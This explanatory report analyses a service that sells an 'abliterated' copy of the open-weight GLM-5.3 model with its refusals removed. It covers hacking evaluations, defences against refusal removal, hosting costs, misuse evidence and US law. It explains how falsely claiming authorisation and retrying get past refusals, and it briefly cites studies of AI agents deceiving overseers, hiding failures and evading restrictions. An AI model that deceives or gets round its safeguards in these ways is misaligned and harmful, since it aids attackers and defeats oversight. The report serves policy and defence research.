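This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment that was not identical. GLM-5.3 still fails at most complete intrusions, and it may have failed many times at the three it completed "at least once".

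An expert can often rescue a failed attempt, while a beginner may not know what went wrong. In Anthropic's most striking result, Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a security researcher's attention. A beginner would probably need to spend more than 20 minutes.

### How willing the unaltered model already was

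TechCrunch tested Abliteration's service with harmful requests and published the results on 3 September. Wright says the service agreed to write code that steals passwords saved in a browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. The results don't show how much danger Abliteration's edit added, because Wright doesn't mention sending the same requests to the unaltered GLM-5.3 or to other models. Wright also doesn't say whether the code or the biological advice would have worked.

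The unaltered model seems to help with hacking nearly as readily as the altered one. Z.ai's official release refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and its predecessor behaved similarly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks as an agent. In July, CAISI and the UK institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the same kind of work.

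This is consistent with the chat tests, in which the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests, because those tests are mostly about other subjects. JailbreakBench has ten requests for each of ten kinds of harm, and only one kind concerns malware and hacking. A model could therefore help with every hacking request in the set and still refuse 90 per cent overall.

The wording of a request probably matters more. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's cyber tasks when the request was openly malicious, but took part 64 per cent of the time when Anthropic presented them as part of an authorised red-team exercise. Campbell and colleagues found the opposite in older American models, which refused more often when a student claimed to have authorisation. Such a claim evidently makes GLM-5.3 more likely to help, though the model cannot check whether the claim is true.

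Irregular's scenarios must have been worded still more favourably than Anthropic's. If GLM-5.3 had a 64 per cent chance of accepting each one, the chance that it would accept all 13 is

0.64¹³ ≈ 0.003

or about 3 in 1,000. The likeliest explanation is that Irregular set technical goals without stating a malicious purpose, though Help Net Security doesn't describe the wording. The form of the work may also have contributed. An agent carrying out an attack mostly handles small technical jobs, such as repairing a script or opening a connection, and each of them looks like ordinary administration. Developers teach refusal largely with single requests that are plainly harmful.

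These figures give a rough idea of what the edit adds for an attacker. Anthropic's abliterated copy took part in every run. An attacker who openly admits to a crime therefore goes from almost no help to nearly certain help. One who falsely claims authorisation goes from 64 per cent to nearly 100. If each attempt were independent, the same lie told three times to the unaltered model would work at least once in

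1 − 0.36³ ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent of cases. The attempts may not be independent, because the model may refuse some tasks every time. Even so, the edit probably adds little for an attacker who is willing to lie and try again, and most criminals presumably are.

Most of the added danger in hacking therefore comes from Z.ai's release. Fasano and colleagues think the base model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. The methods that got around those safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abliteration then removes safeguards that were already fairly weak.

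This also weakens the company's main selling point, because security testers can often manage with the unaltered model. The edit makes the model somewhat more reliable for them, since one that refuses a third of the time is a nuisance even to a tester with a genuine contract. But attackers need the same thing from the model as defenders do, so an edit that greatly helps defenders almost certainly helps attackers too.

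Honest customers can also cause harm if an agent goes beyond its instructions. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operator's control. A refusal might stop an agent that strays from the authorised network into someone else's. But the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's simulations, so it probably wouldn't have stopped often, and here too the edit removes only a little protection.

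### Harms other than hacking

The edit increases the model's willingness to help more on subjects that the unaltered model firmly refuses, but this does not always make it more dangerous. Many models can write a convincing scam message, and so can plenty of people. For the harassment and fraud requests in the chat tests, the edit may therefore greatly reduce refusals while only slightly increasing what a criminal can achieve. It would matter most for help that is scarce, that only a strong model can give, and that could be used to injure many people.

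Biological weapons fit this description best. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. Models that block almost none were available before Abliteration offered one. Three of the unedited models that Weidener and colleagues tested accepted nearly all the protein-design requests that any responsible model should refuse. Abliteration adds a considerably stronger model that also accepts such requests.

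It is unclear how much that strength would help someone grow a pathogen. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on hacking, and Anthropic measured hacking and general science. An answer to a science question is also far from enough to carry out a laboratory procedure successfully, and the edit may make a model more likely to invent answers. Of the two requests that Wright mentions, TechCrunch's request about a pathogen is more worrying, but the practical value of a model's help with it is also harder to judge. Criminals already sell programs that steal saved passwords, so help with writing another adds less danger.

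The most systematic measurements concern terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the models had been altered to remove their safety training. Graders assessed nearly 2,500 replies.

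Each test was one request and one reply, with no jailbreak or second attempt. The testers wrote every request in three versions: one stating a harmful purpose, one giving no purpose, and one in which the user claimed to be a researcher.

| Result of the pilot | Share |
|---|---|
| Complete refusals, all models | 57% |
| Warnings followed by the requested content, all models | 15% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
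| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The last three rows allow a rough estimate of what stripping adds. For someone honest about a harmful purpose, the figure rises from 17 per cent to 89 or more. For someone who lies, it starts at 42 per cent, so the gain is smaller but still large, and much larger than the gain for hacking with GLM-5.3. The estimate is rough because the 17 and 42 per cent are averages over very different models, and because a person refused by one model can try another. Comparing each stripped model with its own original would be better.

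Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Removing refusals would therefore make a great deal of difference to a plotter asking about explosives, but much less to one who wanted advice on staying hidden.

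The model can comply with a request without giving useful help, so Tech Against Terrorism compared its replies with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. It had an agent run the equivalent web searches, then graded the difference, which it calls uplift. Around a third of the replies gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return.

In replies about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond publicly available information at least once, and nine gave accurate information that someone could act on. Only two of the 27 had had their safety training removed, so at least 13 of the 15 and seven of the nine still had theirs.

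This is a good answer to people who say that a model only repeats what is already on the internet. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals made a version of that argument to NPR, the American public radio network, comparing AI to a search engine and its criminal uses to those of any other tool. The pilot suggests that some models give more help than a search, but these include many ordinary models, so this is weaker evidence against Abliteration than it might seem. The pilot measured uplift over the internet, not over the other models a person could use.

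Abliterated models may add danger by encouraging users as well as by giving them instructions. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a terrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a user's plan for a bomb with cheerful praise. Hunter worries about what this might do to a person who has nobody else to talk to. Tech Against Terrorism thinks small encouragements can add up over a long conversation.

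If they are right, a refusal has some value even if a determined person could get round it, because it interrupts someone who is acting on impulse or undecided. Abliteration's edit would remove that interruption. The worry is reasonable, but the pilot didn't test it, because every exchange ended after one reply. Not every unaltered model would interrupt such a person either, since 15 per cent of the replies began with a warning and then supplied the content.

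Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists slightly more efficient without transforming their abilities, because terrorists tend to choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a model stripped of its refusals and run on private hardware is all of those things, and that nobody can monitor it or cut it off. This is fair for a small model, but one as large as GLM-5.3 is neither cheap nor simple to run privately, and the hosted version that Abliteration sells requires an account with a company in California.

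### Who can run a model this large

In May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 free abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, NPR reported. NCITE's research found that abliterated models outnumbered those with refusals removed by other methods. Many of the listings are probably the same few models in different formats, and the counts don't show how many people use the models.

Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals once took a senior specialist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That is true only of small models. A model has to keep its weights in memory while it runs, and GLM-5.3 has roughly 750 billion of them. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) gives 753 billion for GLM-5.2 and says the newer model has an identical design. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 /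 GLM-5.3* puts both in the 744-billion class, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rounds the figure to 750 billion. These differences are too small to affect an estimate of the memory needed.

The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Computers measure that space in bits, with eight bits to a byte, and storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but makes it less precise. With 753 billion weights, the sums are:

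| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB |
| 8 | 753 GB |
| 4 | about 377 GB |
| about 2.3 | 217 GB |

The last row is calculated backwards from Cornelißen's figure for the minimum. At 2.3 bits each, the weights can take only about five different values within a group, so a copy that small has probably lost some of the ability that makes GLM-5.3 dangerous. An ordinary laptop, with perhaps 16 GB of memory, could comfortably hold a model with 9 billion weights, such as PewDiePie's Ajax, which takes 4.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

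GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each word fragment. This saves computation but not much memory, because the model might use any of the weights for the next fragment. It also needs memory for the text it is working on, and a long agent task can involve a lot of text.

Someone who wants to run GLM-5.3 privately can rent the hardware. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 GB of memory, so a machine with eight has 1,128 GB, enough for the 8-bit version with about 375 GB to spare. Tom's Hardware quoted a price of $3.79 per processor per hour, at which the machine would cost about $30 an hour, or $730 a day. The user would also need to know how to set up the machine, and to find or make an abliterated copy of the model.

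Abliteration removes nearly all of that trouble. The 50-step agent job priced earlier costs $15 on Large v2 without the discount for repeated input, and possibly less than $2 with it. The service makes a big difference to a curious amateur, a lone extremist or a petty criminal, who would probably never rent eight processors. It makes much less difference to an organised gang, which can afford $730 a day and may prefer a machine that no AI company can monitor. If the gang used the machine around the clock, renting it might even cost less than paying by the token.

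In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe focuses mainly on this second kind of user. Saxe argues that no single task holds back the criminal economy, which has its own brokers of stolen access, payment systems and markets for attack software. A private AI agent could speed up many tasks at once, so one person could supervise several agents breaking into different networks. If Saxe is right, the greatest danger comes from open weights on machines that criminals control, and closing Abliteration would barely reduce it.

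Amateurs also have better alternatives than it first appears. Other hosting providers offer unaltered open-weight models without adding a filter, and some sold access to abliterated models before Abliteration existed. An amateur hacker could use an unaltered model by falsely claiming authorisation. On this evidence, the service probably adds the most danger when a person lacks the skill to run a large model, wants help on a subject that GLM-5.3 would refuse, and needs a better answer than a small free model can give. That may be a small group, but it could include someone interested in a biological weapon.

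### Evidence of real misuse

The public evidence that people have used abliterated models to cause harm is still mostly anecdotal. NPR describes several X users who said they had used such models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research bombing a building in the United States. None of these reports shows that an attack or a fraud followed, and people in such places may boast.

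Tech Against Terrorism keeps a record of more serious cases. By July it had more than 30 in which AI gave practical help in a real plot or attack. Together, these cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. But the record covers AI of every kind, so it can't show how many of the plotters used a model that doesn't refuse requests. NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots that had their safeguards in place. Some of the deaths linked to AI might also have happened without it.

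Neither NPR nor Wright reports a crime traced to Abliteration. This is only weak reassurance, because NPR's report came out in May, before the company launched its version of GLM-5.3, and investigators often take months to establish what tools a suspect used.

It is weaker still because Abliteration by default stores no prompts or answers. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude to run much of an attack, which it could do because it was able to examine their use of its service. Saxe cites these cases as examples of what private models could make routine. Without stored prompts and answers, Abliteration could not produce a similar account. If someone used both companies' models for identical crimes, only the crimes involving Anthropic's model would be likely to appear in the public record.

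Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 nevertheless predicted that states and other groups would probably use models like it to do real harm, a passage that Wright quotes. Anthropic is a competitor that sells only closed models, and according to Tom's Hardware, it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report. The chief executive of Alice warns that removing refusals has become easy, and AI developers pay Alice to attack and evaluate their models. Both companies may gain customers if people come to fear unrestricted models.

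Their interests give more reason to doubt their predictions than their measurements, because CAISI, which has no competing model to sell, reached much the same view of what GLM-5.3 can do. The prediction of real harm is also about GLM-5.3 and its successors in general, so it could come true without Abliteration's customers playing any part. Abliteration has its own interest in saying that its product mainly helps defenders, and it has little evidence for that claim either, because it doesn't keep customers' conversations.

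## Whether a model's maker can prevent the removal

No developer has yet shown that it can publish a model's weights and reliably stop people from removing its refusals. In small models, researchers have made removing refusals harder and more damaging to the model. They have had more success with leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, which limits the harmful information it can provide once it stops refusing. Most of the protections Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 apply only to the copy on Z.ai's own computers.

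### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for safety during the two weeks before it released the model's weights. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it limited the most sensitive attack features to vetted security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive tests. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

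*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these guardrails temporary, unlike the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of offensive cybersecurity work.

Z.ai can still screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts on its own service. These protections don't apply when someone else runs the weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out. The release also ended the limits on who could use the attack features.

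CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes the same point about the previous model. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. CAISI had not tested an abliterated copy, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

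The delay may have had one lasting benefit, because it let Z.ai's partners use GLM-5.3 to find flaws before attackers had the model, and patches keep working after the weights are public. But two weeks is not much time to fix the more than 2,400 flaws on Z.ai's list, across 269 open-source projects, and users then have to install the patches.

### Spreading refusal through the model

Ordinary refusals are short and similar to one another. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is why a single refusal direction controls so many of them, so they trained models to give longer refusals.

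They had GPT-4o write replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help and explains why. If a user asks how to fake the sender of an email, for instance, the model first describes what email spoofing is. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers and fine-tuned three small models on the mixture. They then abliterated these models and the originals, and gave them all 550 harmful questions:

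| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The new training lowered scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then did more damage than usual. It lowered the retrained Llama 2's score from 46.4 to 41.8 and made about a tenth of its replies incoherent, while the original Llama 2 had lost less than a point. This might deter a company that wants to sell a capable model. But the program grading the replies checked only whether they were safe, so it may have counted some of the incoherent ones as refusals.

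Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their defence only against the standard edit, which calculates one direction from averages. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably try a different method.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tried to hide the refusal direction instead. The method, AMRA, replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins, then adjusts later parts of the model to respond to the stand-ins as they did to the originals. The model should behave as before, but the direction should be harder to find by comparing average activations. In Truong's own tests, AMRA raised refusals after abliteration by only 2 points on a Llama model. On a Gemma model it raised them by nearly 15 points, but the model lost more of its general ability and gave harmful answers about as often as before.

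A broader test came in November from researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences, including AMRA and their own method, on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights. Their score for each defence was

(1 − harm) × (lowest of three quality measures) × (share of MMLU score kept)

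Harm runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the attacked model complies with harmful requests. The quality measures are the shares of replies that make sense, that address the question, and that don't refuse a harmless request. Without them, a broken model would look safe. For example, AMRA cut harm to 0.007 on a small Gemma model, but only 17 per cent of the replies addressed the question. The model scored 0.08 with AMRA and 0.66 with no defence.

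Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. AMRA did worse on four of the seven models with a score for it. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.47 for no defence.

INSEP works by making harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. During training, it repeatedly measures how far apart they are:

separation = (difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances)

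The variance measures how widely individual requests spread around their average. In the earlier example with two numbers, the average harmless request lay 2.2 along the refusal direction and the average harmful one 7.2. If both variances are 1, the separation is 5² / 2 = 12.5. If training brings the averages within 0.5 of each other, it falls to 0.5² / 2 = 0.125. The direction calculated from the averages then has little to do with refusal, so removing it has little effect.

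A model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones would also stop refusing, so INSEP trains the model to keep giving its original refusals and helpful answers. This forces refusal to depend on something other than the direction that abliteration removes. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, harm after standard abliteration was 0.05 with the defence and 0.80 without it. Under the most effective attack, harm was 0.17 with the defence and 0.85 without it.

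These are the strongest results so far against abliteration, but they come from INSEP's own developers. Brugere and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who searches the defended model for a new direction, or one who fine-tunes it, and they say it does not guarantee protection against every attacker. GLM-5.3 has more than 50 times as many weights as the largest model they used.

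INSEP also preserves only the refusals a model already has, so it would have done little about GLM-5.3's existing willingness to help with hacking.

### Making safeguards survive further training

Fine-tuning is the other common way to remove refusals, and researchers have worked on resisting it for longer. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attackers. TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard. It simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how much of the safeguard the attack removed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would remove less of it. It repeats this hundreds of times with different attacks, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

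In the main experiment, the researchers tried to suppress specialist knowledge in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They tested for this knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons, so guessing would score 25 per cent. They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, most of them with 500 steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

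| Subject | No defence | TAR before the attacks | TAR after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

After the same attacks, models with earlier defences again scored at least 61 per cent on the biological questions. But TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product meant to compete with the best.

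TAR did much less to protect refusals, which are what Abliteration removes. In tests by TAR's developers, jailbreaks after fine-tuning attacks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one. The TAR model's score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Two outside teams got worse results with TAR, finding that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore left it out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that developers of defences like TAR often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outsiders test them. *TamperBench* offers a common set of attacks to make these claims easier to compare, and applies nine of them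 to 21 open-weight models.

A few hundred steps is a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. Only one person has to succeed, because whoever removes a model's refusals can publish the modified copy. If a defence had made Anthropic's $4,400 edit of GLM-5.3 ten times as expensive, the first company to make the edit would have paid $44,000, and if it had published the result, everyone else could have used it for free.

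A useful defence would have to withstand both abliteration and fine-tuning, since a company that failed with one could try the other. TAR's developers tested it only against fine-tuning, and INSEP's developers did not test it against fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so its maker can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text on biological subjects that could help someone make a weapon.

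Their filter first looked for listed terms, such as "pathogen". The stricter version discarded any document containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biological questions without answer options. The researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly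 weakened one of the other safeguards.

Someone could still remove a filtered model's refusals. The model would then probably agree to help with a biological weapon but give a poor or invented answer. For a developer worried about weapons, that may be more useful than a refusal that anyone with the file can remove.

But 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $130 at the price Tom's Hardware quoted. They think finding suitable text would be the greater obstacle. The harmless stand-in text they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

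Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. Given a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a document can also read it without a model. That is a fair point about biologists, but an amateur might still need the model to explain the document. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, made models worse at using such documents, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

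Two 2026 papers propose improvements to filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless article can stay in the training data. According to the paper, filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but it is safer than relying on current safeguards added after pretraining.

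Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and suppress the unwanted subject during pretraining. They alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, their test subject. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. Larger models also lost less of their other knowledge under this method.

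All these experiments used models far smaller than GLM-5.3. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites one encouraging result by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives two examples. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. In both cases the developers could name what they wanted to exclude.

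O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this works because scientific facts are precise and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents. A general tendency, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on particular facts, and filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. If they are right, filtering can keep some facts about pathogens out of a model but can't make it refuse harmful requests.

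This method works less well against hacking. A filter could remove guides to breaking into computers, but an attacker also needs to read code, notice a mistake, write a program that exploits it, and work out why the first attempt failed. Programmers do nearly all of this when they fix ordinary bugs. A filter broad enough to remove these skills would ruin the model for programming and for defending networks.

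TAR's low cybersecurity scores came from multiple-choice questions. A model that has forgotten specialist facts may still be able to find a flaw by studying a program and running it, so the scores are not enough to conclude that a developer can suppress hacking.

GLM-5.3 gained much of its hacking skill after pretraining. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, giving it tasks and rewarding success, rather than pretraining a new model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended to the same degree. Filtering the pretraining data might have left the model with less hacking skill at the start, but it could still have learned from practice.

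By August it was also too late for filtering, because Z.ai would have had to pretrain a new model, which it could not have done in two weeks. It might have had time to add longer refusals, since that takes only fine-tuning, but nobody had shown that this works on such a large model.

### Keeping the weights private

Google, which publishes the open-weight Gemma models, told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem. As far as anyone has shown, refusals can be removed from any open model. But developers choose what to teach a model before they publish it, so two models without refusals can differ greatly in how much they can help a criminal.

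The surest way to stop outsiders from editing a model is not to release its weights. Z.ai sells access to GLM-5.3 through its own service, so it could have kept the model closed and still earned money. That would have denied attackers a private copy until someone released the weights of an equally strong model.

Outside researchers would have lost a good deal without open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, and Anthropic could measure the effect of abliteration on GLM-5.3 only because it had the weights. Nearly everything researchers know about the refusal direction and how to defend it also comes from open-weight models. The developer of a closed model decides who may look inside and can withdraw permission.

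Defenders would also lose out if every capable model were closed, because an organisation in Hugging Face's position after its break-in would depend on a supplier agreeing to help in time. O'Brien and colleagues also list less concentrated power as a benefit of open weights, because few organisations can afford to train a large model themselves.

A developer could also publish a less capable version and keep the full one for people it has vetted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes this for closed models, with a filtered version for the public. It finds that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly cheaply, but that doing so would still be expensive for an outsider.

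Z.ai might have done something similar by publishing a version of GLM-5.3 trained without the rewards for finding security flaws. The model's training in programming would probably still have taught it some of the same skills. Others could have tried to add the rest, but they would have had to build their own practice tasks, which is much harder than removing a refusal direction. The public version would have been less useful, though, to the volunteers who maintain open-source software and want to find flaws in their own code.

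## What the law requires and who could be made responsible

No US federal law requires an AI model to refuse anything, so Z.ai was free to publish GLM-5.3 and Abliteration to sell an edited copy. Newer state and European rules on powerful models apply mainly to companies that spend heavily on training, while removing refusals costs very little. Older laws on crime, negligence and advertising cover Abliteration and its customers, but authorities and victims mostly use them after harm has happened.

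### Federal rules

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. The administration introduced the framework in August. According to Gizmodo, the biggest American developers can submit new models for a government safety check, the details of the check are not public, and all open models are exempt. Apart from this framework, Gizmodo found no federal policy requiring developers to build particular safeguards into a model.

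The exemption makes little difference to Abliteration, which is far too small for a framework aimed at the biggest developers and could decline to take part anyway. It matters more for future base models, because the government would not ask to test weights as capable as GLM-5.3's before an American laboratory published them.

At a White House summit on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the large AI companies signed a document in which the companies agreed to regulate themselves. Wright reports that Trump called it "morally binding", so presumably nobody can enforce it in court.

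The government can still act, as it did in June when it used export controls to take Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. One order was enough because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Abliteration also runs its edited model on machines it controls, so a similar order could in practice shut the service down. The legal case would be weaker, though, because anyone abroad can already download the base model.

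Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the launch a wake-up call for policymakers. He objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities "without any regulation" and that American technology was helping to develop and run such models. The first complaint is slightly overstated, because criminal and consumer law still apply, but McGuire is right that no federal regulator had to approve the product. The second concerns processors and computing services as much as Abliteration, and addressing it would require different rules.

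### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used that much computing itself, or intends to, so the law does not cover a company that edits someone else's model using little computing.

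Z.ai probably doesn't either. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for every weight in use. Digital Applied (2026) reported that GLM-5, the first model in the family, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens and uses 40 billion of its weights at a time. Its pretraining therefore took about

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

or roughly a fifteenth of California's threshold. Z.ai trained the later versions further, but it is unlikely to have used 14 times as much computing again. SB 53 therefore seems to miss both the company that made the most cyber-capable open-weight model and the company that removed its refusals.

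SB 53 allows even the companies it covers to publish a model that refuses nothing. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach and uses the same computing threshold, so it is no more likely to apply to Abliteration.

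Members of Congress have put forward three broader proposals, none of which is law. Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Whether they would reach Abliteration depends largely on whom they treat as a developer and what they treat as a release:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. It would stop a product like Large v2 only if an edited copy of a published model counted as a new release.
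- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. That could cover an agent that strays into the wrong network, but a model that helps a thief steal passwords is doing what its user intended.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so Abliteration would have to worry mainly about the power to block a model.

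A rule based on what a model can do would catch cheap edits more reliably than one based on training costs. If such a rule covered GLM-5.3, it would also cover an abliterated copy with nearly the same abilities. But someone would have to test each model, whereas a developer can estimate its computing before training begins.

### Crimes and lawsuits

A customer who breaks into a computer with help from Abliteration's model commits the same crime as someone who uses any other tool. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorisation, and federal fraud law covers most phishing. A tester with a client's written permission has authorisation, so that document matters much more than anything typed into the model.

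The seller's position is less clear. Someone who helps with a federal crime can be guilty of it too, but a prosecutor generally has to prove that they knew about the crime and meant to help. A fraudster's requests go to a program, and probably nobody at Abliteration reads them. Three older cases give some idea of how courts might look at this:

| Case | What the defendant provided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
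| Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) | A social network that Islamic State used | The Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack |
| Rice v. Paladin (1997) | A manual for contract killers | An appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher |
| United States v. Bondars (2018) | Scan4you, a service for checking whether antivirus programs would detect a file | A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who helped run it, and he received 14 years in prison |

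Twitter offered the same service to everyone, and the court did not think knowing that some users were terrorists made the company their accomplice. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. Scan4you could have served honest programmers, but prosecutors persuaded the jury that Bondars had built it for hackers.

Abliteration currently looks closer to Twitter, because its product has many lawful uses and its terms require customers to have permission for their targets. A prosecutor would quote the "doesn't say no" line from its advertising, and the company would point to its pages for security teams. An internal message showing that staff knew a particular customer was a criminal would probably matter more than the advertising.

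Courts may treat a person or company as knowing something if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out. A prosecutor might use this argument against a service that stores no prompts and doesn't properly check who its customers are. But Abliteration has an ordinary reason not to store clients' security data, and suspecting that some customer is a criminal is different from suspecting a particular one.

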